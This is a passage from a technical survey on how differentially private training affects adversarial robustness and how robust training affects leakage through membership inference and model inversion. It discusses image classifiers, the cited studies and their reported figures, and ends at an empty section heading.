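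With settings chosen for robustness, the noise affects robust accuracy much less. At 4/255, robust accuracy rises only from 68.9% at ε = 2 to 71.1% at ε = 8. In a third set of classifiers, tuned separately for clean accuracy at each privacy budget, robust accuracy is 1.6% at ε = 2, 5.3% at ε = 4 and 4.3% at ε = 8, compared with 12.0% without privacy. It no longer rises steadily with ε in this set because the learning rate and the clipping norm change along with the noise.

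None of these robust accuracies is exact, because the attacker changes pixels and the frozen network is nonlinear. They depend on both how far the features move and how far they must move to flip the last layer's prediction. All the SimCLRv2 classifiers share the same frozen network, so differences between them come from the last layer, but the attack reveals only differences that an attacker can exploit by changing pixels.

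The strength of the attack is a smaller concern. The appendix lists a step size of 0.1 for PGD. If that is on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a single step is about six times the whole perturbation budget of 4/255, so the search is crude. But APGD, a version of the attack that adjusts its own step size, gives the same accuracy as PGD, 68.85% for the private classifier at ε = 2 and 53.56% for the non-private classifier.

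### Feature dimension and random perturbations

Wang and colleagues also train only a last layer on CIFAR-10, and only they vary the number of features. To measure the feature shifts mentioned earlier (a median β of about 0.10 for the vision transformer and 0.20 for ResNet-50), they scale every feature vector to length 1 and use each class's average vector as its ideal feature.

This scaling makes the transformer look better than the theory suggests, because vectors of length 1 have an average squared distance from their class mean of at most 1, while the theorem's worst case for β = 0.10 and 768 features is 7.7. This may be why private fine-tuning works well even though β exceeds the theoretical limit.

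The angles between the class means are harder to interpret because it is unclear whether the reported cosines are signed. With ten classes, the ideal cosine is −1/9, or about −0.11. Wang and colleagues compare their measurements with +1/9 and report medians of 0.08 for the transformer and 0.11 for ResNet-50. These are close to the ideal if they are absolute values, but if they are signed, the class means are typically less than 90° apart, possibly because the features still share a common offset.

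In the main experiment, they fine-tune on the transformer's features for ten passes at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. To get fewer than 768 features, they sample coordinates, and to get more, up to about 10,000, they copy the whole vector. On clean test features, the private classifier's accuracy hardly depends on the dimension. They then add Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 to every test feature. The noise lowers the accuracy of both private and non-private classifiers, but only the private classifier gets much worse as the dimension rises.

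Copying features adds no information. A rotation can turn several copies of a vector into one longer copy followed by zeros, so the experiment resembles that of Song and colleagues, who appended empty features to Cod-RNA. Unlike theirs, it also perturbs the extra directions at test time. If the feature vectors keep the same length as the dimension d grows, the perturbation changes the classifier's output through the noise-free weights with a standard deviation of 0.32‖w0‖2, regardless of d. Its effect through the weight noise is about 0.32τ√d, which grows with d. This agrees with the measured difference between private and non-private training.

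However, the perturbation is random and large. If the feature vector has length 1, Gaussian noise with variance 0.1 in each of 768 coordinates is nearly nine times as long. An attacker who knew the weights would need a much smaller perturbation to move the score as far. For the same typical change per coordinate, matching the signs of the weight noise moves the score about 22 times as far as random signs do with 768 features, and about 80 times as far with 10,000. The experiment therefore supports the theory of random perturbations but does not test the steeper prediction for adversarial ones.

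A simulation with ideal features, ten classes and 10,000 examples gives similar results at ε = 1. Unequal class sizes alone do not reduce accuracy, but accuracy falls when the training features also have a constant offset of 0.1. Perturbing the test features by up to 0.1 per coordinate also reduces accuracy.

Wang and colleagues test principal component analysis by adding the same Gaussian noise to training and test features and keeping the leading 10, 50 or 100 components. Keeping 10 works best, and this number is close to the nine directions that ten ideal class means span. Keeping 100 does not improve robustness, probably because the other 90 components carry little information about the classes and each adds noisy weights. They do not measure the benefit against perturbations chosen by an attacker.

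### A missing experiment

No published study appears to vary the dimension, the number of examples and the privacy budget together while measuring exact flipping distances. Ghazi and colleagues measure exact distances, but at only one dimension per dataset. Wang and colleagues vary the dimension but use random perturbations.

Among work from 2025 and 2026, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* is the most closely related, but it studies nonlinear networks, and its theory measures robustness by the loss under attack, which changes with the scale of the weights. It also describes a sharp threshold, below which privacy noise barely affects clean accuracy and above which accuracy collapses. Flipping distances in a linear classifier should shrink gradually well before such a threshold, so an experiment that records only accuracy could miss most of the effect on robustness.

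The missing experiment would need little computing power and no adversarial attacks. With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and an agreement between the gradients of a = 0.1, the formula predicts that privacy noise leaves 55% of r2 for 10,000 examples and 100,000 features. Quadrupling the number of features should reduce this to 31%, and doubling the number of examples as well should bring it back to 55%. The same runs could measure a, which these predictions assume and which no study has reported for real data.

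## Evidence from neural networks trained with private gradient descent

DeepFool approximates a neural network as linear near a given input. It estimates the flipping distance by dividing the gap between the predicted class's score and a rival's by the length of that gap's gradient with respect to the input. The gradient serves as a local substitute for a weight vector, since in a two-class linear classifier it is proportional to w everywhere. If privacy noise lengthens the gradient without widening the gap, a network's flipping distance should shrink for the same reason as a linear classifier's.

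The comparison can fail because later layers may weaken or amplify the noise in earlier ones. It can also fail because the gradient changes from one input to the next, so an attack that follows it can miss a nearby decision boundary and make a fragile network look robust.

### The first attack studies

In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with and without DP-SGD. For the private network, they used a clipping norm of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1.3, and reported ε below 5 for δ = 10⁻⁶. The private network classified 96.5% of clean test digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for the non-private network.

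The accuracy gap between the two networks grew under attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel by the same amount in the direction of the loss gradient's sign, which is the best possible ℓ∞ attack on a two-class linear classifier. At size 0.12, it widened the gap from 2.6 points to 15.4. Forty steps of PGD at size 0.1 reduced accuracy to 80.4% for the non-private network and 60.9% for the private one. DeepFool estimated that the private network's average flipping distance was 15% lower in the ℓ∞ norm (0.131 instead of 0.154) and 16% lower in the ℓ2 norm. A 15% shorter flipping distance can lower accuracy by 20 points because so many digits have flipping distances near the ℓ∞ averages. At size 0.2, even the non-private network's accuracy is only 10.2%.

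Tursynbek and colleagues also tested the networks on MNIST-C, a set of digits with common corruptions such as blur and fog. Raising the noise multiplier from 0.7 to 1.5 lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on clean digits and 3.9 points on corrupted ones. The private and non-private networks differed most under changes in brightness, with accuracies of 27.6% and 96.7%, respectively. Brightening a digit lightens its black background, including many pixels that never vary in training. In a linear classifier, the weights on those pixels would contain only noise. The comparison with these networks is loose, though, because a convolutional layer uses the same weights across the image.

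In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the convolutional layers were pre-trained on a similar dataset, and only the three fully connected layers were trained privately. With private training, the average ℓ2 and ℓ∞ flipping distances both fell by about 11%, but the published values can't be right as labelled. The non-private network's ℓ2 distance is listed as 0.178 and its ℓ∞ distance as 0.268, yet an ℓ2 flipping distance is never smaller than the ℓ∞ one. Swapping the labels would at least make the order possible.

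Their evidence on curvature is weaker. The largest curvature of the loss with respect to the input was about 100 times higher in the private MNIST network, which they take as a sign that its decision boundary bends more. But a linear classifier's logistic loss is also curved, although its boundary is flat. The curvature of this loss is s(1 − s)‖w‖2², where s is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong class. If s rises from 0.01% to 1%, the curvature rises about a hundredfold with no change in the boundary. Private networks are often less confident, which could explain much of the difference.

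Tursynbek and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of clipping from that of noise by lowering the clipping norm C while keeping the noise fixed. Robustness fell, and they concluded that tight clipping reduces robustness by itself. But lowering C with the same noise raises the noise multiplier, so the experiment also increased the noise relative to the clipped gradients.

In some settings privacy seemed to help. When C was 3 or more, accuracy levelled off under strong FGSM attacks, and it levelled off at a higher value as C grew. Tursynbek and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients help training escape poor solutions.

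### Gradient masking

A plateau like this is suspicious because an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey. A classifier must then give every image the same label, so its accuracy on MNIST can be at most about 11%. If accuracy levels off well above 11% as the limit on pixel changes approaches 0.5, the attack must have failed to find perturbations that exist.

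Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, investigated why. In gradient masking, a network's gradients are zero, extremely large or otherwise uninformative, so attacks that follow them fail even though the decision boundary is close. Typical signs are that gradient-free attacks outperform gradient-based ones, or that more steps and larger perturbations stop improving the attack. Gradient masking cannot obscure a linear classifier's flipping distance, because the formula for that distance needs only the weights.

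They trained two convolutional networks on MNIST, a version of LeNet and one of their own design, and attacked 1,000 correctly classified digits. One attack, the boundary attack, uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

PGD stalled after about ten steps on the two custom networks trained with C = 10 and a noise multiplier of 2 or 3, and it never fooled either network on all the digits. The boundary attack fooled them on 98% and 94% of the digits with an ℓ2 perturbation of length 1, compared with 19% for the non-private network. The networks that looked robust to PGD were therefore among the easiest to fool. Many of their gradients were zero and others were very large, with values at one layer between −200 and 200 instead of −10 and 10.

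Boenisch and colleagues also produced gradient masking on purpose. Even the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slower gradient-based method that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, needed longer perturbations against three of these masked networks than against the non-private network (1.34 to 1.82, compared with 1.20). The boundary attack fooled the same three networks on 81% to 95% of the digits with perturbations of length 1.

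### Same privacy guarantee, different robustness

Their tables also include networks trained with clipping but no noise, so the effect of clipping can be separated from that of noise. The next table gives the ℓ2 perturbation that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed, presumably averaged over the digits, and the success rate of the boundary attack at length 1.

| Training | LeNet, perturbation needed | LeNet, boundary attack | Custom, perturbation needed | Custom, boundary attack |
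|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.21 | 27.5% | 1.20 | 19.1% |
| C = 1, no noise | 1.11 | 38.0% | 1.41 | 19.5% |
| C = 1, multiplier 1.3 | 1.06 | 38.5% | 1.37 | 21.6% |
| C = 10, no noise | 1.12 | 41.2% | 1.38 | 17.0% |
| C = 10, multiplier 1.3 | 0.83 | 57.2% | 0.45 | 86.9% |
| C = 10, multiplier 3 | 0.15 | 91.5% | 0.50 | 93.6% |

Clipping alone makes LeNet somewhat more vulnerable to adversarial examples and has a mixed or favourable effect on the custom network's robustness. Noise does little harm at C = 1 and a great deal at C = 10, although the privacy guarantee is the same for both because it depends only on the noise multiplier. A possible explanation from the linear account is that raising C above the length of most gradients adds noise but no signal.

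Bu and Zhang respond to both studies by arguing that a private model's robustness depends on its training settings, not on privacy itself. They recommend small clipping norms with large learning rates, and report robust private models on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CelebA (photographs of faces) and CIFAR-10. The table supports their advice on the clipping norm, but it does not show that good settings always prevent a loss of robustness, since LeNet remains slightly easier to fool even at C = 1.

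Hayes and colleagues also used small clipping norms, 1 for a three-layer network on MNIST (ε = 3.8) and 0.1 for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 (ε = 8). Under 100 steps of PGD, the accuracy curve of each private network looked like a shifted copy of the non-private one, but they do not specify whether the shift was downwards or sideways. If it was downwards, private training lowers accuracy by about the same amount at every attack size, so the attack does not widen the gap between the two networks. If it was sideways, smaller perturbations are enough to flip the private network's predictions.

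Adversarial training helped their private networks slightly less than their non-private ones. On MNIST it raised clean accuracy from 99.0% to 99.2% without privacy but lowered it from 96.1% to 94.4% with privacy. The shortfall in robust accuracy was larger on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to its higher dimension. But the two experiments also differ in privacy budget, clipping norm, network and attack size, any of which could explain the difference.

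Boenisch and colleagues tested more directly whether attackers exploit the noise, by trying perturbations made for one network on another. In a linear classifier, a perturbation made for the noise-free weights w0 also works on the private weights w0 + ξ, because the noise barely changes its effect. Much of the length of a perturbation made for the private weights lies along ξ, and that part has little effect on another classifier. Perturbations should therefore transfer better from non-private to private models than the other way round, and in the experiments they did. Perturbations for the more private networks also looked like random speckle, while those for the non-private network formed coherent regions.

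In their experiments, perturbations transferred better between private networks with small clipping norms than from the non-private network to private ones. If noise were the only difference between private and non-private networks, the opposite should happen, because the noise is independent in each network. Private networks seem to share some other weakness, perhaps caused by clipping.

### A bound on the loss under attack

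*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* is the main attempt to derive these effects for a network. Each input consists of two patches of d numbers. One patch contains a feature vector u that identifies the class, and the other contains only Gaussian noise. The network has m filters for each class k, with weights w_k1, …, w_km, and computes the score

F_k = (1/m) · sum over filters r and patches j of max(w_kr·x_j, 0).

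Taking the maximum with zero is the standard ReLU function. Training changes only the filters.

The central quantity is the feature-to-noise ratio ‖u‖2/ν, where ν is again the standard deviation of the privacy noise per coordinate of the averaged gradient. The upper bound on the clean loss contains a privacy term inversely proportional to this ratio. A lower bound on the expected clean loss contains a term inversely proportional to the square of the ratio, so the network performs worse on clean data when the ratio is low enough.

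For the loss under an ℓp perturbation of size r, the paper proves only an upper bound. It adds to the clean bound a term of order

[TC/m + √(Td)·ν/m + √d·σ0] · r·d^(1−1/p),

where σ0 is the standard deviation of the random starting weights. The proof limits how much a perturbation v can change one filter's response by ‖w_kr‖2‖v‖2, and then limits the length of the filter. In the worst case, the T clipped gradients all point the same way and add up in proportion to T. The noise vectors have length √d·ν each and point in random directions, so their sum grows only as √T.

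The bound is looser than necessary for ℓ∞ attacks, because its last factor is d, while the usual inequality between the norms gives √d. With √d, the noise term grows as d√T·ν, the rate in the paper's introduction. The factor 1/m in the noise term is also doubtful, because the update rule adds noise at full strength to every filter.

However, the noise in different filters partly cancels. For perturbations too small to switch any filter on or off, the gap between the two scores is a linear function of each patch, and its weight vector is a signed sum of the active filters divided by m. If half of the 2m filters are active and each has weight noise τ, the noise in that vector is τ/√m per coordinate. With 32 filters per class, this is 5.7 times smaller than τ. The linear account then applies to the network locally, with less noise than in a single weight vector.

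The paper interprets the extra term as evidence that noise makes networks easier to attack by making their weights grow, but an upper bound on the loss cannot establish this. Doubling every filter doubles the extra term in the bound, even though growth alone does not move the decision boundary, just as in a linear classifier. The part of the bound due to ordinary gradients, TC/m, grows faster with the number of steps than the noise part does at fixed ν, so the same reasoning would imply that long training makes networks easier to attack even without privacy.

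The ratio of the two parts is more informative. With full batches and a fixed privacy budget, ν = C√(T/(2ρ))/n, and dividing the noise part by the gradient part gives

√(d/(2ρ))/n.

This is the noise-to-signal ratio of the linear classifier when all gradients agree (a = 1). It does not depend on the scale of the weights or the number of steps. A theorem about flipping distances in networks would probably need a similar ratio that uses the actual length of the learned signal instead of its upper limit.

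The paper tests its theory by training a network with 64 filters on 450 synthetic examples made of patches of 100 numbers each. It varies ν and uses PGD attacks of size 0.02. The loss under attack rises with the noise for some groups of examples, but the clean loss generally rises too, so part of this increase may be unrelated to the attack. The experiment doesn't measure robust accuracy or flipping distances.

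### Digits with padding

A second experiment uses real images. Each image is given a border in the background colour and then shrunk back to its original size. A wider border leaves less room for the object, which lowers the feature-to-noise ratio. All networks are trained with ε = 3, δ = 10⁻⁵ and C = 0.1, and the PGD attack has size 4/255.

| Padding | 0% | 26% | 50% | 62% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
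| MNIST, clean | 97% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| MNIST, attacked | 95% | 89% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 58% | 54% | 51% | 48% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, attacked | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The MNIST rows show that clean accuracy can be a poor guide to robustness. At 62% padding, the network has lost 3 points on clean digits and 75 points under attack. A vision transformer shows the same pattern. As padding rises from 0% to 75%, its clean accuracy falls from 93% to 91% and its accuracy under attack falls from 78% to 20%. The CIFAR-10 rows provide little evidence about robustness because the network has almost none to begin with.

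Both experiments report only private networks, and the privacy budget is the same in every column while only the images change. Without results for a non-private network on the same images, one cannot tell how much of the fall from 95% to 1% is due to privacy noise.

The linear account suggests that, in such a control, padding would lower r∞ only under privacy, provided the strokes keep their contrast. Without noise, a linear classifier that starts from zero gives the empty border no weight. The score and ‖w‖1 then shrink in proportion to the area of the digit, and r∞ stays the same. With noise, every border pixel adds about 0.8τ to ‖w‖1, so r∞ falls. But shrinking a digit also turns thin strokes grey, which brings the classes closer together with or without noise, and a convolutional network starts from random weights that may respond to the border. A non-private network could therefore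 lose much of its robustness too.

Another test in the paper varies the number of training images of the digit 5. With 3,000 images, the private network's accuracy on that digit is 97% both with and without an attack. With 500 images, it is 93% without an attack and 83% under attack. This fits the prediction from the linear case that small samples hurt robustness more than accuracy, although this test also lacks a non-private comparison.

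As a remedy, the paper proposes freezing the least important weights during training so that they receive no further noise. With 77% of the weights frozen, LeNet's accuracy on MNIST at ε = 1 rose from 95.1% to 96.7%. Having fewer noisy weights should also increase flipping distances, but the paper reports only clean accuracy for this method.

### When noise helps a network learn

*Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies almost the same kind of network and finds that noise can improve the network. One patch of each input contains the signal yμ, where y is the label, and the other contains Gaussian noise with standard deviation σp per coordinate. The network uses a modified ReLU that is nearly flat just above zero. Its slope is (z/κ)^(q−1), with q at least 3, for a response z below a threshold κ, and 1 above κ.

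Because of the flat part, a filter learns slowly at first. With q = 3, a filter whose response to the signal is a tenth of κ learns the signal at 1% of full speed. If the noise patches are much longer than the signal, the filters' responses to them cross the threshold first. Training then memorizes the noise patches, the training loss falls towards zero, and the gradients vanish before the network has learned the signal. Shi and colleagues prove that the test error then stays at 11% or more. Privacy noise moves the weights at random and pushes some filters past the threshold for the signal as well. Those filters then learn the signal at full speed, and stopping early gives a test error of at most 1%.

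This requires the ratio of the noise patches' length to the signal's, σp√d/‖μ‖2, to lie between roughly n^(1/q) and √n. In their simulation with n = 1,000 and d = 2,000, noisy and ordinary training both reach almost 100% accuracy when the ratio is 4.5. At a ratio of 13, noisy training reaches 100% and ordinary training reaches 95%. At 22, noisy training reaches 95% and ordinary training reaches 75%. For q = 3, the two larger ratios lie inside the required range and the smallest lies below it.

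*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* attributes the difference between the two results to dimension, since its theory covers moderate d and Shi and colleagues' theory requires very large d. One of their conditions requires d to grow as m⁴n², which is 10¹⁴ for the simulated network. But the benefit appeared at d = 2,000, so the activation function probably matters more. The ordinary ReLU has a slope of 1 for any positive response, and a linear classifier always learns at full slope, so neither has the obstacle that the noise removes here. Larger starting weights might also remove it without privacy noise, since the theorem on ordinary training assumes small starting weights.

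The simulated training is also not very private. The paper's formula gives ε ≈ 42 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for 100 steps at the highest patch noise. In place of a clipping bound, the formula uses the typical length of an input from the assumed distribution, but differential privacy must hold for unusual inputs too. Shi and colleagues measure only test accuracy, so the network could have learned the signal and still have short flipping distances.

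### Randomized smoothing

Attacks give only an upper limit on robustness. Randomized smoothing gives a lower one. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation ω to an input many times and predicts the class that the network chooses most often. If the top class has probability p1 and the runner-up p2, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

(ω/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2))

can change the smoothed prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With ω = 0.25, p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.1, this certified radius is 0.32. In practice one has to estimate the probabilities, which lowers it. If all of 1,000 draws agree, one can be 99.9% sure only that p1 exceeds 0.993, so the radius cannot be more than about 2.46ω.

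Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, combine smoothing with private training. Their method, DP-CERT, makes several noisy or adversarial copies of each training image and averages the gradients of all the copies before clipping. One person's image still contributes a single gradient of length at most C, so the copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee. Smoothing doesn't weaken it either, because it happens after training. The researchers trained small networks from scratch on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of test images they could certify as correctly classified at radius 0.25, with ω = 0.25 and, for the private networks, ε = 3.

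| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.6% | 55.5% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD | 88.3% | 53.2% | 3.3% |
| DP-SGD with noisy copies | 95.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| DP-SGD with adversarial copies | 96.0% | 75.9% | 44.3% |

Training with noisy copies raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3% to 41.8% and lowers clean accuracy only from 89.7% to 87.6%. Adversarial copies do about as well but take much longer to compute, so Wu and colleagues advise against them. DP-SGD alone gives higher certified accuracy than ordinary training on MNIST but lower certified accuracy on the other two datasets. Low certified accuracy partly reflects a network's failure to recognize noisy images, regardless of how far clean images must be moved to flip its predictions. The table also has no non-private network trained with either kind of copy, so it does not show how much privacy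 lowers certified accuracy when both private and non-private training use copies.

Wu and colleagues also looked at individual MNIST images. In the private network, most images had smaller input gradients than in the ordinary one, but a second group had very large gradients. They suspect this happens because clipping limits the influence of hard examples, so the network never learns them properly. An average over the test set could then hide a minority of images on which the network is very easy to fool.

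As explained earlier, smoothing never changes the predictions of a two-class linear classifier. Its certificate adds nothing either. The noise makes the score Gaussian, with mean w·x + b and standard deviation ω‖w‖2, so the predicted class has probability

p1 = Φ(|w·x + b| / (ω‖w‖2)) = Φ(r2/ω),

and p2 = 1 − p1. Substituting both into the formula gives a certified radius of

(ω/2) · (r2/ω + r2/ω) = r2.

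For any ω, the certified radius equals the classifier's flipping distance before smoothing. In the earlier example, weight noise cut this distance from 1 to 0.45. With ω = 0.25, the top class has probability Φ(1.8) = 0.964, and the certified radius is 0.25 · 1.8 = 0.45. Smoothing can improve a network by averaging over its curved boundary, but it cannot correct the tilt of a linear classifier's flat boundary.

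For the logistic loss without clipping, training on copies of the inputs with Gaussian noise adds ω² · s(1 − s) · w to the average gradient. This term acts as weight decay on every weight, including unused weights. Like adversarial training, it removes some of the privacy noise that shortens the flipping distance. The effect is slow because s(1 − s) is at most 1/4. At ω = 0.25, the decay strength is at most 0.016, so with a learning rate of 0.1 it takes at least 640 steps to reduce the noise already in an unused weight to about a third. The decay weakens as the classifier becomes more confident.

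## Whether robust training leaks more about the training data

So far, privacy has meant the guarantee that noisy gradient descent provides. Other researchers study whether making a model robust exposes its training data. They attack trained models, most of which have no privacy guarantee, and measure how much they can learn about the data.

Researchers test for leakage with two kinds of attack. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular example was in the training set, often by exploiting a model's greater confidence on examples it was trained on. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like, such as the face of a person the model recognizes.

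A privacy guarantee sets an upper limit on what any attacker can learn about one record. With ρ = 0.5 and even odds beforehand, no attacker can correctly guess whether a record was in the training data more than 69% of the time. A successful attack sets only a lower limit, so if one attack on an unprotected model is right 55% of the time, another could still do much better.

Adversarial training does not change the upper limit on the success of attacks on a private classifier, provided that the clipping norm and the noise stay the same. It can still make these attacks more successful, but only up to that limit.

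### Membership inference against robust networks

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tested six robust training methods on neural networks trained on images without differential privacy. Half of the examples used to test the attacks came from the training set, so randomly guessing whether an example was in that set would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the success rate of the best attack.

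| Dataset | Ordinary network | Most exposed robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 55.9% | 76.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 75.7% |

Measured as the excess over 50%, the attacker's advantage grew by factors of about 4.5, 2 and 3.5.

Song, Shokri and Mittal attribute the increase to overfitting. Adversarial training requires correct predictions throughout a neighbourhood of every training image, and the network learns to do this far better on those images than on new ones. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network classified 96% of perturbed training images correctly but only 47% of perturbed test images. Its predictions also depended more on individual training images. When the researchers removed some of these images and retrained, confidence on the removed images changed more for the robust network than for the ordinary one.

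Leakage rose with the amount of adversarial training. Perturbing half of the CIFAR-10 training images instead of all of them lowered the attack's success from 75.7% to 67.2%, and reducing the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 2/255 lowered it to 66.5%.

Robustness did not always increase leakage. On Fashion-MNIST, membership inference succeeded 50% to 53% of the time against networks trained with three methods for provable robustness, compared with 57.1% for the ordinary network. Those networks fitted even their training images poorly, so they leaked little about them. In another test, the researchers added a penalty that makes the network treat clean and perturbed images alike. Robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose from 68.1% to 78.7% and the attack's success fell from 64.5% to 51.5%, while clean accuracy dropped by about 4 points. This suggests that overfitting causes the leak and that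 robustness need not. Song, Shokri and Mittal leave open whether robustness and privacy fundamentally conflict.

They also found higher membership leakage with PixelDP, whose privacy guarantee covers an image's pixels and not the training examples.

An attack's average success rate can hide large differences between classes. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the strongest attack was right 91% of the time for cats and 69% for cars. Differential privacy limits how much can leak about each record, including the most unusual ones.

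### A linear classifier that can leak more or less

*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020) studies the question in a linear classifier without privacy noise. Each of the d features has mean θ in class +1 and −θ in class −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The loss is −y w·x, and every weight must lie between −W and W. Hayes measures leakage by the gap between average test loss and average training loss, since a larger gap makes members of the training set easier to recognize.

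Multiply each feature by the example's label and average over the training set. Ordinary training sets the feature's weight to W if this average is positive and to −W if it is negative. The expected loss gap is then

dW√(2/(πn)) · e^(−nθ²/2).

Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget c makes a feature worth using only if its average exceeds c in absolute value. The paper's formula reverses the sign of the weight when the average falls short, but a weight of zero gives a lower adversarial loss. With this correction, the gap becomes

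(dW/2)√(2/(πn)) · (e^(−n(θ−c)²/2) + e^(−n(θ+c)²/2)).

The paper's main conclusion still holds after the correction. For d = 100, n = 10 and θ = W = 1, the gap is 0.17 with ordinary training and 3.6 with adversarial training at c = 0.5. Individual losses have a standard deviation of about 10, so an attacker using only the loss would be right about 57% of the time for the robust classifier and barely more than 50% for the ordinary one.

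The increase comes from a shift in the threshold at which a weight changes. One example can affect a weight only if the feature's average lies near that threshold. Adversarial training moves the threshold from 0 to c, which is closer to the typical average θ, so more weights depend on individual examples.

At c = 2θ, the threshold is as far above θ as zero is below it, and the gap is about half that of ordinary training. But an attacker with this budget can turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other, and Hayes acknowledges that such perturbations can change the true class. Exact training would set nearly all the weights to zero, so the classifier would learn little and therefore leak little. Hayes reports no test errors at this budget for n above 2, perhaps because gradient descent left small weights that the exact solution removes.

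For budgets below θ, where robust classification is possible, adversarial training leaks less than ordinary training only when the training set is small. With θ = 1 and c = 0.5, it leaks more once there are two training examples. With features a tenth as strong (θ = 0.1 and c = 0.05), it starts to leak more at about 100 examples. Hayes found a similar pattern in deep networks on CIFAR-10. With 200 to 500 training images and a budget of 8/255, the robust networks were less vulnerable to membership inference than the ordinary ones, but with larger training sets they were more vulnerable.

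Neither linear classifier satisfies differential privacy, not even the one with a gap of 0.17, because one extreme example could reverse any of its weights.

### Model inversion and features that are not robust

Early evidence on inversion agreed with the results on membership. In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training made three kinds of inversion attack feasible on CIFAR-10. When an attack searches an ordinary network for a typical member of a class, it tends to end at a pattern that means nothing to people, because the network responds strongly to many such patterns.

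This idea later became the basis of a broader theory. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) argues that defences against inversion work by making networks rely on non-robust features. These are patterns that help classify new images, but people can't see them and small perturbations can reverse them.

Torp and colleagues studied networks that recognize 530 or 1,000 celebrities. The attacker has a network's weights and uses an image generator to reconstruct each person's face. A reconstruction counts as recognized if a separate network identifies it as that person. They predicted the share of recognized reconstructions from each network's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy at three perturbation sizes. Across 18 networks, some undefended and some with one of three types of defence, a linear regression had an adjusted R² of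 0.934 and an average error of about 5 percentage points. A regression designed for outcomes between 0 and 1 had a pseudo-R² of 0.952.

They report that the relation held across 56 specifications, but its strength varied. With a second inversion attack, the adjusted R² of the linear regression fell to 0.628. For defences that obstruct the attack's gradients, it was 0.355, and none of the robustness measures was a significant predictor.

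The regression also fits five coefficients to only eighteen networks. The perturbations are 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001 of the pixel range, all smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. At the smallest size, robust accuracy is often almost identical to clean accuracy (96.0% and 95.8% for one undefended network), so the regression can hardly separate the two.

The causal test is stronger evidence. Torp and colleagues trained ten networks and randomly chose half of them for "anti-adversarial" training, which teaches a network to follow tiny perturbations towards a wrong class. This reduced the share of recognized reconstructions from 84% to 6.5%. In their main comparison, such a network kept a clean accuracy of 93.9%, but a perturbation of 0.00001 cut its accuracy to 11.9%. Random assignment shows that the extra training caused the drop in reconstructions, but it doesn't establish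 that non-robust features were the reason. The training could have made the attacker's search harder in some other way.

Another of their experiments shows that inversion and membership inference can give very different measures of leakage. They shuffled the labels, so that a network could fit the training images only by memorizing them. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set and 0.1% on the test set, but inversion failed. Membership inference would be almost perfect here. Someone who knew an image's assigned label and guessed "member" whenever the network predicted that label would be right more than 99% of the time.

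### Stronger attacks and a second judge

In a follow-up study, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) covered more defences and tested whether the attacks had been too weak. They examined 52 networks, covering 13 training methods, two datasets and two architectures. Simple changes to the attack's search raised the share of recognized faces on the same networks from 10.5% to 69.2% for one defence and from 40.1% to 87.3% for another, so the low initial figures reflected a weak attack. The anti-adversarial network in the same comparison stayed at 5.8%, which makes it less likely that its training had merely obstructed the original search.

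Smith and colleagues fitted the regression to 16 networks trained with the original methods and used it to predict leakage for 32 others. With the standard attack and judge, the pseudo-R² on the 32 networks was 0.598. With the stronger attacks and an adversarially trained judge, it rose to 0.740, and the root-mean-square error fell from 28 to 16 percentage points. The coefficients from the first study had given only 0.317, but they were also fitted to a different set of networks.

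The relation therefore extends to more defences, but its coefficients are unstable. In the first study, higher robust accuracy at the smallest perturbation went with more leakage after adjusting for the other measures. The coefficient for that accuracy is negative in all four main regressions of the follow-up, so the first study's estimates of how much robustness a model loses for each point of privacy gained are unreliable.

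Whether adversarial training leaks more about the training data than ordinary training depends on which judge evaluates the reconstructions. Both columns of the next table use the same reconstructed faces, which come from the standard attack on one dataset.

| Training | Recognized by ordinary judge | Recognized by robust judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial, smaller budget | 67.6% | 93.4% |
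| Adversarial, larger budget | 43.0% | 90.1% |
| Anti-adversarial | 5.8% | 4.2% |

Each judge recognizes more faces from networks trained the same way it was, and Smith and colleagues treat neither judge's results as the truth. A third measure, the distance to real photographs according to another face-recognition network, is inconclusive. Reconstructions from the network with the smaller budget are slightly closer to the photographs than those from the ordinary network, and those from the network with the larger budget are slightly farther away.

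### Linear classifiers with noisy weights

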